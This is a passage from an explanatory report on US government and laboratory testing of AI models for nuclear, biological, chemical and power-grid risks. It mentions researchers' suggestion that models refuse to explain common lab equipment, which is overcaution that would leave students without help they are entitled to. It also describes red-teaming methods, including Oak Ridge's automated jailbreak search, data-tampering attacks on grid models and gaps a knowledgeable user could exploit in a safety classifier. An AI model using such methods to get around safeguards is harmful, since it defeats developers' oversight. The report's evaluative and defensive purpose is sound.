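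This was a sensible way around the problem, and NNSA's check gives the labels more authority than a company could give them alone. But Anthropic generated the test prompts from NNSA's examples and built the classifier from NNSA's indicators, so the test mostly measured whether the classifier had learned NNSA's idea of a suspicious conversation. It could not show how the classifier would handle an approach NNSA had not thought of. It is also unclear from Anthropic's announcement whether the final scores came from fresh prompts or from prompts that had already guided the revisions, which would tend to inflate the scores.

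Secrecy probably also limits the classifier. NNSA had to write the indicators so that people at Anthropic could read them. If a question is suspicious only because of a classified fact about weapon design, NNSA could hardly list it without hinting at that fact. The classifier may therefore be weakest against a user who already knows what to ask, such as a scientist in a foreign weapons programme.

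### What the test figures imply

In the test, the classifier flagged 94.8% of the harmful prompts, passed the other 5.2% as benign, and flagged none of the benign prompts. It labeled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (Axios, 2025) at first described the mislabeled harmful prompts as benign conversations flagged as harmful, but Axios later corrected the story.

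Roughly 73% of the prompts were harmful. The classifier's only errors were harmful prompts that it missed, so the share of harmful prompts equals the overall error rate (3.8%) divided by the miss rate (5.2%).

Anthropic gave the number of prompts only as "hundreds". FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put it at more than 300. If there were exactly 300, the results would have looked approximately like this:

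| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 208 | 11 | 219 |
| Benign prompts | 0 | 81 | 81 |

The detection rate is reasonably reliable because it is based on 219 harmful prompts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 97%. The claim of no false positives is much weaker because it is based on only 81 benign prompts.

If the classifier wrongly flagged 3.7% of benign prompts in the long run, it would still have about a 5% chance (0.963^81) of letting 81 in a row through. By the statistical rule of three, after *n* trials without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Here 3/81 is 3.7%.

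Because harmful conversations are rare, even a false-positive rate of 3.7% would make most flags false. If 10 of a million conversations were harmful and the rest resembled the benign prompts in the test, the classifier would catch nine or ten of the harmful ones but also flag about 37,000 harmless ones. Only about one flag in 3,900 would be correct. The overall accuracy of 96.2% does not reflect this, because Anthropic measured it on a set of prompts that were mostly harmful.

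The figure of 37,000 is an upper limit. The true rate of false alarms may be close to zero, and most people who use Claude never mention anything nuclear, so most real conversations should be easier to classify than the test prompts. But the test was too small to show that the rate is that low. To bring the upper limit down to 0.1%, Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 benign prompts with no false alarms, and even that rate would allow up to 1,000 false alarms in a million conversations.

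### Deployment and the second review

By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was running the classifier on part of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. The classifier soon raised false alarms when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, flagging some conversations that were only about those events.

Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second step that it calls hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together. A question about how close a country is to having a nuclear bomb might look suspicious on its own, but alongside many similar questions from the same week, it looks like it came from someone following the news.

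If this second review correctly dismissed 99% of the 37,000 false alarms in the example, 370 would remain, which a small team could read. Without the review, the team would have to read thousands of harmless conversations for each real one, and would probably start to skim. A reliable second review also lets a company set the classifier to flag more conversations, because the extra false alarms take up less staff time. The 99% is an illustration, since Anthropic has given no error rates for the review.

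The second review can't catch harmful conversations that the classifier misses, because it looks only at those the classifier has flagged.

Anthropic reported that the deployed classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts that the company's own red-teamers sent Claude during routine tests. This is better evidence than the synthetic test because the red-teamers did not know the classifier was running and were not writing prompts for it. However, they were still professionals imitating an attacker, and Anthropic did not describe any real attempt at misuse that the classifier had caught.

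The approach is also less suited to open-weight models. Anthropic can monitor Claude because the conversations pass through systems it controls, but the developer of an open-weight model can't monitor copies that people run on their own computers. Zhang and Henderson argue that if people could recover nuclear secrets from published weights, the weights themselves might count as Restricted Data, and nobody could take them back.

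### The Frontier Model Forum's nuclear workstream

Anthropic offered its approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it founded with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum has a workstream on nuclear and radiological threats, whose early conclusions suggest that testing a model's knowledge of weapon design covers only part of the problem, and perhaps not the largest part.

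In 2025 the forum held workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. VCDNP (2025) observed that AI developers had discussed nuclear weapons less than biological or chemical ones, possibly because progress seemed to require nuclear expertise and access to secrets. The workshops avoided this obstacle by focusing on an earlier stage, the security of civilian nuclear facilities and materials.

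Experts at the workshops named the two most severe outcomes as the theft of enough material for a nuclear device and sabotage that causes a nuclear facility to release a large amount of radiation, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026). In discussing theft, the forum refers mainly to the highest international category of material, which starts at 2 kilograms of plutonium or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form.

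The forum argues that the main obstacle to building a weapon is getting the material, not the knowledge. This is a serious objection to tests that concentrate on weapon design, because a terrorist group with a perfect design still cannot build a bomb without fissile material. The argument is weaker for a government that already produces enriched uranium, because such a government may lack only the design knowledge that NNSA's experts are best placed to test for.

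The forum identified several ways AI might make theft or sabotage easier. A model could gather scattered public information about a plant and infer where it is vulnerable. It could help plan an attack and simulate different versions of it, or write convincing messages to deceive staff. Nuclear plants have long been fairly open with the public about safety, which was less risky when an attacker had to request documents one by one and read them all.

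None of this depends on secret physics, and most of it would apply equally to a dam or a power station, so it is hard to cover with a list of forbidden nuclear knowledge. A classifier built to detect weapons development could easily miss a conversation about guard rotas and delivery schedules. The forum suggests that testing and strengthening the security of the facilities themselves may be more useful than concentrating on the models.

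The forum expects AI to speed up existing nuclear threats more than create new ones, and does not treat it as an urgent new danger, because nuclear sites already use several independent layers of protection and guard the most dangerous material most heavily. The forum calls these findings preliminary, since they rest on expert discussions and not on experiments with models.

The workstream may next develop evaluations that need no classified or sensitive information. Developers could run these tests themselves, compare their results and perhaps publish some of them. The evaluations would not replace NNSA's work on weapon design, where the correct answers are still secret.

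### Can anyone check the results?

Outsiders cannot tell whether NNSA's tests are reliable because the details are secret. If the questions are too easy or the testers too few, a dangerous model could pass. An overcautious examiner might also mistake textbook physics for real help with building a weapon. Anthropic and NNSA both have reasons to call their partnership a success, and nobody without access to the classified results can contradict them.

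The Federation of American Scientists objected that no outside body checks the government's classified cyber tests. The same objection applies to nuclear testing, because NNSA supplies the questions, the answers and the examiners. NSM-25 required DOE to comment on whether its own methods were adequate, but only to the president.

The case for secrecy is that publishing results could spread the danger the tests are meant to find. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* warns that publications on AI and nuclear threats may create "information and attention hazards", and the forum releases such material only after expert review. An information hazard is a harm that comes from spreading true information. If NNSA published a list of the weapon problems that a model could solve, readers would learn which model to use and what to ask. An attention hazard arises when a publication draws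 people to a danger they might otherwise ignore. The Atomic Energy Act may in any case forbid publishing the most informative results.

This is a convincing reason to withhold questions and answers, but a less convincing one to withhold almost everything else. Without helping anyone build a weapon, NNSA could probably publish how many models it has tested, when it tested them, how many hours its experts spent and whether a developer changed a model afterwards. It could also let a second group of cleared experts repeat some of the tests. For example, Los Alamos might check Livermore's grading without any secret leaving the weapons laboratories. That would catch honest mistakes, though both laboratories would still answer to NNSA.

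Secrecy also causes difficulties for developers who have no relationship with NNSA. Zhang and Henderson point out that private conversations with officials may work for a few large companies, but smaller developers need a clear procedure as their models become more capable. They want the government to publish thresholds for when a model raises questions of nuclear secrecy, and guidance on how to test for it. They also question whether restricting information will remain workable if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets. They suggest that the government might then do better to focus on later stages of weapon development than on the information itself. The forum's emphasis on guarding nuclear material is consistent with this suggestion.

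### Other developers and the dispute of 2026

The Department of Energy says it tests the safety of frontier models in general, on behalf of the whole government, but does not name the companies involved. Anthropic is the clearest public example of a participating company. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that other developers could easily adopt the classifier. The Frontier Model Forum's 2026 update lists classifiers among possible safeguards but does not name any company that has adopted this one.

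Anthropic's own publications from 2026 add little. With each major model, the company issues a system card, which is a long report on how it tested the model before release. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks under a single heading in its account of the release decision. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, lists chemical and biological weapons among the dangers the company tested for under its own safety policy, but does not list nuclear weapons. This does not show that nuclear testing had stopped, because the summary covers evaluations under Anthropic's own policy, and a company could not publish NNSA's results.

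Between those two releases, Anthropic clashed with the government over its refusal to drop its ban on using Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported that the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology on 27 February. By then, Claude was available to staff at Livermore, one of the three weapons laboratories, and at Lawrence Berkeley, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

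The following week, an NNSA spokesperson confirmed to Salem that DOE was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (*Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). Trump had given agencies six months, until late August, to phase out the technology. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth also declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred companies that do business with the military from dealing commercially with it. Taken literally, that ban could apply to contractors that run DOE laboratories and also work for the Pentagon.

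Neither the order nor NNSA's statement specified whether the nuclear-risk tests would continue. DOE could have exempted them because they examine Claude for dangerous knowledge rather than use it to write code or analyse data. But red-teaming Claude requires running it, and Trump had told agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology. If DOE applied the order strictly, the government would have lost access to the developer with which it had the best-documented record of testing for nuclear risk.

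The classifier was less exposed to the dispute, because Anthropic runs it to monitor its own customers and could keep using it without the government's help. Updating it would be harder, since the indicators came from NNSA's red-teaming, and new ones would have to come from experts who had tested newer models.

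## Testing models for chemical and biological risk

DOE leads the government's nuclear testing of AI models, but it shares chemical and biological testing with the Departments of Commerce and Homeland Security. It also has less of an advantage over other testers in these fields, because much of the relevant knowledge is in journals and textbooks, and universities and companies employ many people who can judge whether a model's answer is right.

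### Knowledge and skill

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that an untrained person attempting a biological procedure often lacks skill more than knowledge. Growing cells, for example, requires keeping microbes out of a dish for days and noticing when the cells look unhealthy. Biologists usually learn these skills from colleagues in the lab. Such know-how, which is hard to put into words, is called tacit knowledge.

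Written questions are a poor measure of how much a model helps a novice. Experts write most biology benchmarks, in technical language, and a model that answers them well may still be of little use to a novice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) suggests that novices may not know what to ask next or recognise a wrong answer. The only way to find out how much a model helps them is to compare novices who use it in a laboratory with novices who work without it.

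### The Los Alamos evaluation

On 10 July 2024 OpenAI and Los Alamos announced that they would run an experiment of this kind. OpenAI's researchers had already found that GPT-4 gave a "mild uplift" in providing information relevant to biological threats, but their participants had completed only written tasks. OpenAI (2024) explained that someone who can describe every step of a laboratory technique may still be unable to perform it on real samples.

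The researchers planned to test GPT-4o, including a real-time voice system that OpenAI had not yet released. A participant could point a camera at the bench and ask what to do next, without describing the equipment in writing. The tasks were standard and safe, such as putting foreign genetic material into a host organism, keeping cells alive and separating them in a centrifuge. They stood in for more dangerous work that requires similar skills. The researchers wanted to measure how much GPT-4o improved people's accuracy and their chances of completing the tasks.

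OpenAI planned to test both novices and trained scientists. In its announcement, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) noted the danger that a model could help non-experts, but mentioned only experts when it described the experiment. All the participants in the study that Los Alamos eventually published were novices.

### What Los Alamos found

Romero-Severson and three colleagues posted their results in December 2025. OpenAI gave them access to the models, but Los Alamos paid for the work from its internal research fund. The researchers thanked Tejal Patwardhan of OpenAI, who had spoken about the planned evaluation in Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024).

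The team dropped the camera and voice features during preparations. Volunteers who tried a multimodal version of ChatGPT found that it interrupted too often, and they struggled to give the camera a good view of the bench. It also kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button, according to *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia researcher. The team switched to OpenAI's o1, which caused fewer problems of this kind.

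Ten laboratory employees with no hands-on biology experience took part. Five could use o1 and the internet, while the other five had only the internet. Over three days, each tried to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, and anyone who failed could try once more. The researchers then checked the product by mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass.

| Outcome | With ChatGPT | Internet only |
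|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Researchers confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

These differences are too small to show that ChatGPT helped. If it had no effect, its users would have led by at least this much on the first attempt about 26% of the time by chance, and on each of the other two outcomes 50% of the time.

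Los Alamos and OpenAI had been more confident before the preprint appeared. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, the January 2025 announcement that it would supply models to the weapons laboratories, called the collaboration "successful". In July 2025, Los Alamos's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* said the findings showed ways AI can improve novices' skills, for good or ill. The study recorded how people used the model but could not establish that the model made them more likely to succeed.

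Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal hypothesis testing makes little sense for uplift studies, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record where people get stuck and how the AI helps or misleads them. The invented equipment instructions led them to suggest that a model could refuse to explain how to operate common laboratory machines. Such refusals would also inconvenience the many students who use those machines.

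Their approach is a good way to learn how a model helps, but a company deciding whether to release one also needs to know how much it helps, and measuring that takes enough participants. The researchers' own rule of thumb is that the group with AI should be roughly as large as the inverse of the probability that an attacker would give up after a failed attempt. An attacker with a 1% chance of giving up calls for about 100people, while five would suit a not very determined attacker with a 20% chance.

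They also concede that nobody can run such a study for every new model, because each study takes weeks or months. They propose running one or a few large experiments, finding the points where AI makes a difference, and turning those points into automated tests that a laboratory can repeat on each new model.

### A full uplift trial

The largest public experiment of this kind took place outside DOE. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it between June and August 2025 with a co-author from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its funders included Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum. The three companies whose models Active Site tested were all among the Forum's founders. The funders advised on the experiment's design but had no authority over it.

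Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other also had the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions. Nobody taught them laboratory technique or gave them a protocol, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

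The five tasks used safe materials to represent the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The measured uplift was slightly negative, but the difference was only about one person.

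Too few people in either group succeeded for this result to show that the models were useless. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The observed rate without AI was so much lower that even if the models had nearly doubled it, to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the improvement.

Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks together. They estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value of 1 would mean no effect, so the data are compatible with no help or even some harm, although they estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helped. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance. The upper end of the interval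 matters most for safety, since it suggests that these AI models did not make novices several times more capable. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly concludes that there was probably no large effect.

With AI, 68.8% of participants managed to grow cells, compared with 55.3% without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The models helped less with assembling DNA, because they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. People who used the models more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Participants with and without AI both rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle a pipette teaches more than reading about it.

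The participants' task was easier than a real attacker's in some ways and harder in others. They did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, but they could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had only eight weeks. The models in the trial are now more than a year old, so a real attacker might use better ones, and might also use equipment that automates some of the handwork. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

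Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and claim that a language model can put into words much of the knowledge such a project requires.

The trial offers them some support. More than half of the participants without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor. But these novices had only the internet, so their success doesn't show that AI adds much. And about 94% of all participants did not complete the core sequence, which suggests that difficulty builds up when someone has to do several hard tasks in a row.

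### The risk group at Los Alamos

Los Alamos assigned its part of the OpenAI work to a new unit, the AI Risks and Threat Assessments Group (AIRTAG), which OpenAI called the AI Risks Technical Assessment Group. Los Alamos said the group would develop strategies for understanding AI's benefits and reducing its risks, and would promote the secure use of AI tools.

Los Alamos does not appear to have published anything under the group's name since. The E. coli study is the closest thing to a public product, and one of its authors, Nick Generous, had spoken for the group in 2024. By November 2025 he belonged to the laboratory's National Security AI Office. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from that office and elsewhere at Los Alamos, argues that the current American defence programme, which predates capable AI, cannot preserve national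 security by itself. The paper discusses defence policy and does not test a model. It is unclear whether the office absorbed the risk group or the two exist side by side.

### Chemical testing

Even less is public about chemistry. The clearest example from DOE's laboratories is CHEMRISK, a set of questions that Argonne developed with experts at Livermore. *EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one small part of a method for judging whether AI models make good research assistants. Argonne developed the method, including this safety test, as part of AuroraGPT, its project to build AI models for science.

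CHEMRISK tests how well a model can interpret chemical structures, help design molecules and work out how to make them. It concentrates on how densely a material packs as a crystal and how much energy goes into forming it, two properties that matter for explosives and propellants. These properties are proxies, so a model could predict both very well and still perform poorly on questions about nerve agents, where toxicity and the route into the body matter more.

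The published scores come from a subset of multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o and o1 both scored 100% on chemical understanding and 60% on synthesis. On design, o1 scored 100% and GPT-4o 40%. The paper does not give the number of questions, but the scores are all consistent with five per category, which would make the design gap three questions. The underlying data come from established chemical databases and patents, which a model may have seen in training. Cappello and colleagues call the benchmark a proof of concept, and it is hard to treat it as more than that.

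Livermore and Pacific Northwest do not appear to have published any test of whether a frontier model could help someone make a chemical weapon. Pacific Northwest does have people who work on the wider problem, and *PNNL Experts Share Their Insights* (Taylor, 2025) reports that two of the laboratory's advisers spoke at a forum on emerging technologies and weapons of mass destruction. It is less clear whether Oak Ridge, Sandia or the other laboratories have published such tests. The laboratories may have done classified work, which their 2024 agreement with Commerce allows.

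### The roadmap for classified tests

In NSM-25, President Biden asked DOE, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute to write a roadmap by 22 May 2025 for classified tests. The roadmap had to cover both chemical and biological threats, although the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) covers only the biological ones. The White House wanted the agencies to consider which tests to run and on what scale, how to protect sensitive information, and how to sustain the work over time. It also asked for safeguards so that nobody "misconstrued" the tests as "offensive capability development".

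The United States has renounced biological and chemical weapons, and the treaties it has joined forbid developing them. If a government scientist asked a model how to produce a pathogen and then tried the method in a secret laboratory, the test could look to a foreign government exactly like a weapons programme, and the secrecy protecting the test would make the suspicion harder to dispel. Testing models for nuclear risk hardly raises this problem, because the United States openly has nuclear weapons and NNSA designs them. Harmless substitutes, like the bacteria at Los Alamos, avoid much of the difficulty but leave some doubt about how well the results apply to dangerous organisms. The memorandum left the agencies to work out the safeguards.

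They also had to decide what counts as a dangerous answer, because chemistry and biology have no counterpart to Restricted Data. In a report on chemical and biological threats, Homeland Security had already recommended standards for "unacceptably dangerous responses" from language models, according to FedScoop. The department also suggested requiring additional credentials for users of high-risk scientific databases.

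Biden also gave the laboratories defensive work. DOE and other agencies building AI on biological and chemical data had until 21 June 2025 to support biosecurity tools, such as software that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Screening can stop a dangerous order regardless of which model the buyer consulted, so it could help even if model tests missed a danger.

It is unclear whether the agencies completed the roadmap, or whether DOE started the pilot project for classified tests that was due two months later. The agencies had to submit the roadmap to the president's national security adviser but did not have to publish it, so they could have finished it without the public knowing.

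## Testing AI for the power grid and research on test methods

Power companies use AI to forecast demand, plan maintenance and watch for faults. DOE's laboratories mainly test whether companies can trust these systems during a cyberattack or an equipment failure, rather than whether the systems could help someone build a weapon. A model could pass the weapons tests because it knows nothing useful about bombs or pathogens, and still cause a blackout by giving a grid operator bad advice. In a 2023 order, President Biden called for testbeds that covered threats to critical infrastructure, but DOE did not announce its Mjölnir and Stormbreaker testbeds until 2026.

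### How AI on the grid can fail

An AI system for the grid typically learns from years of operating records, then predicts outages or recommends what an operator should do next. It can make mistakes without being attacked, such as recommending a plausible action that an experienced operator would know to avoid. Huffman (2025) explains in *TAIGR*, an article for Idaho National Laboratory, that an attacker can also cause errors by altering the system's data or the model itself.

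If a model predicts that demand in a region will reach 9,500 megawatts and it reaches 10,000, the operator will be 500 megawatts short, roughly the output of a medium-sized gas power station. The shortfall is the same whether the error came from a mistake about the weather or from false meter readings that someone fed the model, so a useful test has to cover both accidents and attacks.

DOE runs its work on these problems through a programme called AI-FORTS. The department's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* lists three aims for the programme: to defend the grid against attackers who use AI, to use AI to defend the grid, and to protect the grid's own AI systems from attack. Only part of this work is testing. Many of the projects fall under the second aim, which involves building capabilities.

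### Mjölnir

On 14 April 2026, DOE's Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER) and Livermore announced Mjölnir, a testbed where users upload AI models and attack them. According to the department's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), the results indicate how likely a model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely or to expose sensitive data, and how it performs when something fails or an attacker has already broken in.

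A company would want these results as well as an ordinary accuracy score. Suppose model A forecasts demand with an average error of 2% and model B with 3%. When a tester changes a few sensor readings by amounts too small for an operator to notice, model A's error rises to 9% and model B's to 4%. Model A is better on a normal day, but a company that expects attacks should probably buy model B.

To test for leaks, a tester might query a model repeatedly to recover records from its training data, such as one household's hourly electricity use, which would show a burglar when the house is usually empty. To test for failures, the tester could cut off the data from a substation and see whether the model detects the loss or keeps treating the last reading as current.

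Electric utilities, grid operators, equipment vendors, AI suppliers and research institutions can use Mjölnir. DOE presents the testbed as part of the Genesis Mission and as an aid in deciding where to use AI, but it has announced no pass mark. It does not appear to have published any scores, a list of the attacks or the number of users, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding the tests are or whether the industry has adopted them.

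A comparison between models holds only for the attacks the testers ran, so a model that resists all of them may still fail against a new one. Unless Livermore has arranged some other connection, the upload step also seems to suit small, specialised models better than frontier models, because a company that rents a frontier model over the internet does not have the weights to upload.

### Stormbreaker

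Three months later, CESER and Livermore extended Mjölnir with Stormbreaker, which tests language models and AI agents. An agent is a model that can use tools and take actions, such as reading a sensor log and then sending a command to a circuit breaker. Stormbreaker tests them in power systems and operational technology environments, where software controls physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and valves.

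The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) explains why a fixed set of questions is not enough to test an AI agent. An agent's performance depends on the underlying model, its standing instructions, the user's prompts, any guidance on particular skills, the tools it can use and its environment. An ordinary benchmark varies only the model. With three options for each of these six factors, there are 729 possible configurations, and a benchmark that compares three models in one set-up covers three of them.

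Stormbreaker offers two ways to explore the rest. In *configuration transfer*, the tester changes one or more factors, keeps the others constant and measures the difference. For example, the tester could give an agent the same fault twice, once with permission to operate breakers and once with permission only to advise. In *limit discovery*, the tester makes a scenario steadily harder until the agent fails. A fixed test with two broken sensors would give the same rating to an agent that can cope with at most two and an agent that can cope with eight.

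Even so, a tester has to choose what to leave out. Changing one factor at a time in the example above takes only 13 configurations, the starting one and two alternatives for each factor. But it misses dangers that arise from combinations, such as a vague instruction that does no harm unless the agent also controls a breaker. Language models also vary in their answers to the same prompt, so the tester needs to repeat each run. Running all 729 configurations 20 times each would take 14,580 runs.

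DOE says operators can use Stormbreaker to test how well AI supports defensive tasks and how well it could help an attacker. The second use makes the testbed more like the weapons tests, because it measures what a malicious person could do with a model. The same skills are often useful for both attack and defense. For example, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2026) used Anthropic's Claude to build ALOHA, an agent that reconstructs reported cyberattacks so that defenders can test their systems against them.

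Stormbreaker has no published metric, result or user count either. DOE invites organisations to email for a demonstration. As with the nuclear tests, secrecy is easier to justify for details that would help an attacker than for summary figures, such as average scores on defensive tasks.

### Checking an agent's answer against physics

Research published elsewhere shows more clearly how to score an agent on grid work. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) starts from the premise that a correct answer in power engineering has to obey the physics of the network. An agent might write a convincing plan that sends 120 megawatts through a line with a limit of 100. A person skimming the explanation, or another language model judging it, could miss the mistake.

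The benchmark therefore requires the agent to submit its solution in a fixed format. A program recalculates the relevant quantities, checks them against the network's limits, and returns a score between 0 and 1 with a list of violations. It records the agent's explanation but does not score it, so a well-written explanation cannot raise the score of an impossible plan.

*PowerBench* (2026), by researchers at Tongji University, Johns Hopkins University and other institutions, provides a public score, which the DOE testbeds so far lack. Because real operating data are confidential, the researchers assembled their own dataset of almost 25,000 operating documents and two years of hourly readings from 761 devices. Agents had to find the relevant evidence, use tools and reason about what they found. The best frontier model reached 74.2% joint accuracy. This result measures ordinary competence,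 since nobody was attacking the models, and accuracy would probably be lower under attack. A utility would want much higher accuracy before letting an agent act without supervision.

### From simulated grids to real equipment

Idaho National Laboratory can test AI beyond simulation because it has a full-scale test grid that operates at up to 138 kilovolts, the voltage of a real transmission line. In 2025 it launched the Testing for AI Grid Resilience (TAIGR) initiative to find weaknesses in AI used for grid management. At the first TAIGR workshop, many vendors eager to sell AI tools acknowledged that they had no systematic way to assess the risks. DOE's Grid Deployment Office then funded the AMARANTH project to address the industry's concerns.

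Huffman describes TAIGR as a voluntary programme with a transparent method, modelled on a DOE scheme that tests industrial control equipment for security flaws. In August 2025, TAIGR's working groups still had to develop the test procedures. Idaho's physical grid is an advantage because a simulation contains only the faults and delays that its designers thought to include. However, Idaho has not yet shown publicly what it has learned about AI from using the grid.

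One option between a simulation and a whole grid is to connect some real devices to a simulated network. The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) is developing such a testbed for local distribution systems and microgrids. It is also working with Cornell Tech on a structured method for red-teaming the AI in these systems in collaboration with the developers. In a related project, NLR attacks AI models that other researchers designed to protect solar panels, batteries and similar small power sources. Tools that detect cyberattacks can become targets too, because an intruder who can stop them from detecting attacks can then work unnoticed.

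Sandia National Laboratories' STAISYS project will put AI into emulated energy systems, simulate attacks, and estimate the damage and the uncertainty of that estimate. This should help a utility tell whether a difference between two models is real or due to chance. Sandia's *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* describes the project's goals, but results are not yet available.

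STAISYS is the only one of Sandia's four new AI-FORTS projects that is mainly about testing AI. The other three use AI to detect or respond to attacks on the grid. One of them, CyPhyAI, may carry out some responses autonomously, so it will need the kind of testing that STAISYS is meant to provide. A false alarm from an autonomous system could disconnect customers, where one from an advisory system would only waste an operator's time.

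At an industry conference on 18 November 2026, officials also talked mostly about using AI. MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026) quotes an Argonne manager on a new AI model of the grid that calculated 4,000 times faster in demonstrations than most utilities can. That speed would help planners examine many more possible failures, but it does not show how the model behaves when someone tampers with its data.

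### Automated attacks at Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Center for Artificial Intelligence Security Research (CAISER) studies attacks on AI in general, including AI for drones, satellite imagery and monitoring nuclear proliferation. According to the laboratory's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the center examines models and the hardware, data supply and people around them. Its partners include the Department of Homeland Security and the military research agency DARPA.

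CAISER's director, Edmon Begoli, told GovCIO Media & Research that people need months to assess a model, which is too slow for an agency that wants to deploy one within a month (*DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure*). The center's answer is Photon, which runs on Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer and automates the search for weaknesses in models. *ORNL Develops Photon Framework to Detect AI Vulnerabilities at Scale* (Jamison, 2026) reported its introduction in March 2026.

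Photon adapts DeepHyper, a program that Oak Ridge researchers originally used to find the best settings for training a neural network. Photon instead searches for the settings that make an attack most effective. It first tries published attacks, then refines those that work while looking for others. Many attacking programs run at once and share their findings directly, without waiting for a central manager. The search ends when the target model's performance stops getting worse.

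Photon can try 60,000 jailbreak prompts an hour on Frontier. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer has restricted. A human red-teamer who spent five minutes on each prompt would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work, to try as many. Photon also kept 1,920 of Frontier's graphics processors busy more than 95% of the time, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery*.

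These figures measure how fast Photon attacks, but Oak Ridge announced no success rate against any named model. Many of the 60,000 prompts may be small variations on a few ideas, so their number is a poor measure of how many different weaknesses Photon can find. People could not read 60,000 answers an hour, so software presumably decides which attacks succeeded. If it wrongly counted even 1% of the prompts as successes, it would report 600 false successes an hour. Human red-teamers still have a role in checking the results and thinking of attacks unlike any in the literature.

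### Argonne's tests of research assistants

Argonne's main published work on evaluation assesses how good a model is as a scientist's research assistant. Cappello and colleagues, whose CHEMRISK benchmark covers chemical risks, designed four kinds of test for this. They described the work as it stood in February 2025, and the models in it are now well behind the frontier.

| Method | What the researchers did | Finding |
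|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Tested models on 4,425 astronomy questions, which an AI model had written from review articles | Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 85.0% and GPT-4o 80.4% |
| Open responses | Set 80 research coding problems, split into 338 steps | Leading models solved at most 7.7% of the complete problems |
| Lab-style experiments | Had experts take several models through the same research problem and grade each answer | On one problem, GPT-4o needed five prompts to reach the key insight and o1-preview needed one |
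| Field-style experiments | Recorded 180 conversations between Argonne researchers and o1-preview | 59% of researchers reported a noticeable gain in productivity, but only 21% saw notably novel solutions |

The first two rows show how much a model's apparent ability depends on the choice of test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered most of the astronomy questions but was among the models that solved hardly any of the coding problems. To solve one, a model had to get every step right and combine the steps into a working program, so a single early mistake could make the attempt fail.

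The lab-style experiments are closer to real research but harder to generalise from. Two researchers spent five or six hours comparing models on one task. On a problem about saving a model's state during training, Perplexity Pro, which can search the web, earned top grades partly because it found the published paper containing the solution. Scientists want an assistant to do this, but the result does not show that the model could have solved the problem on its own.

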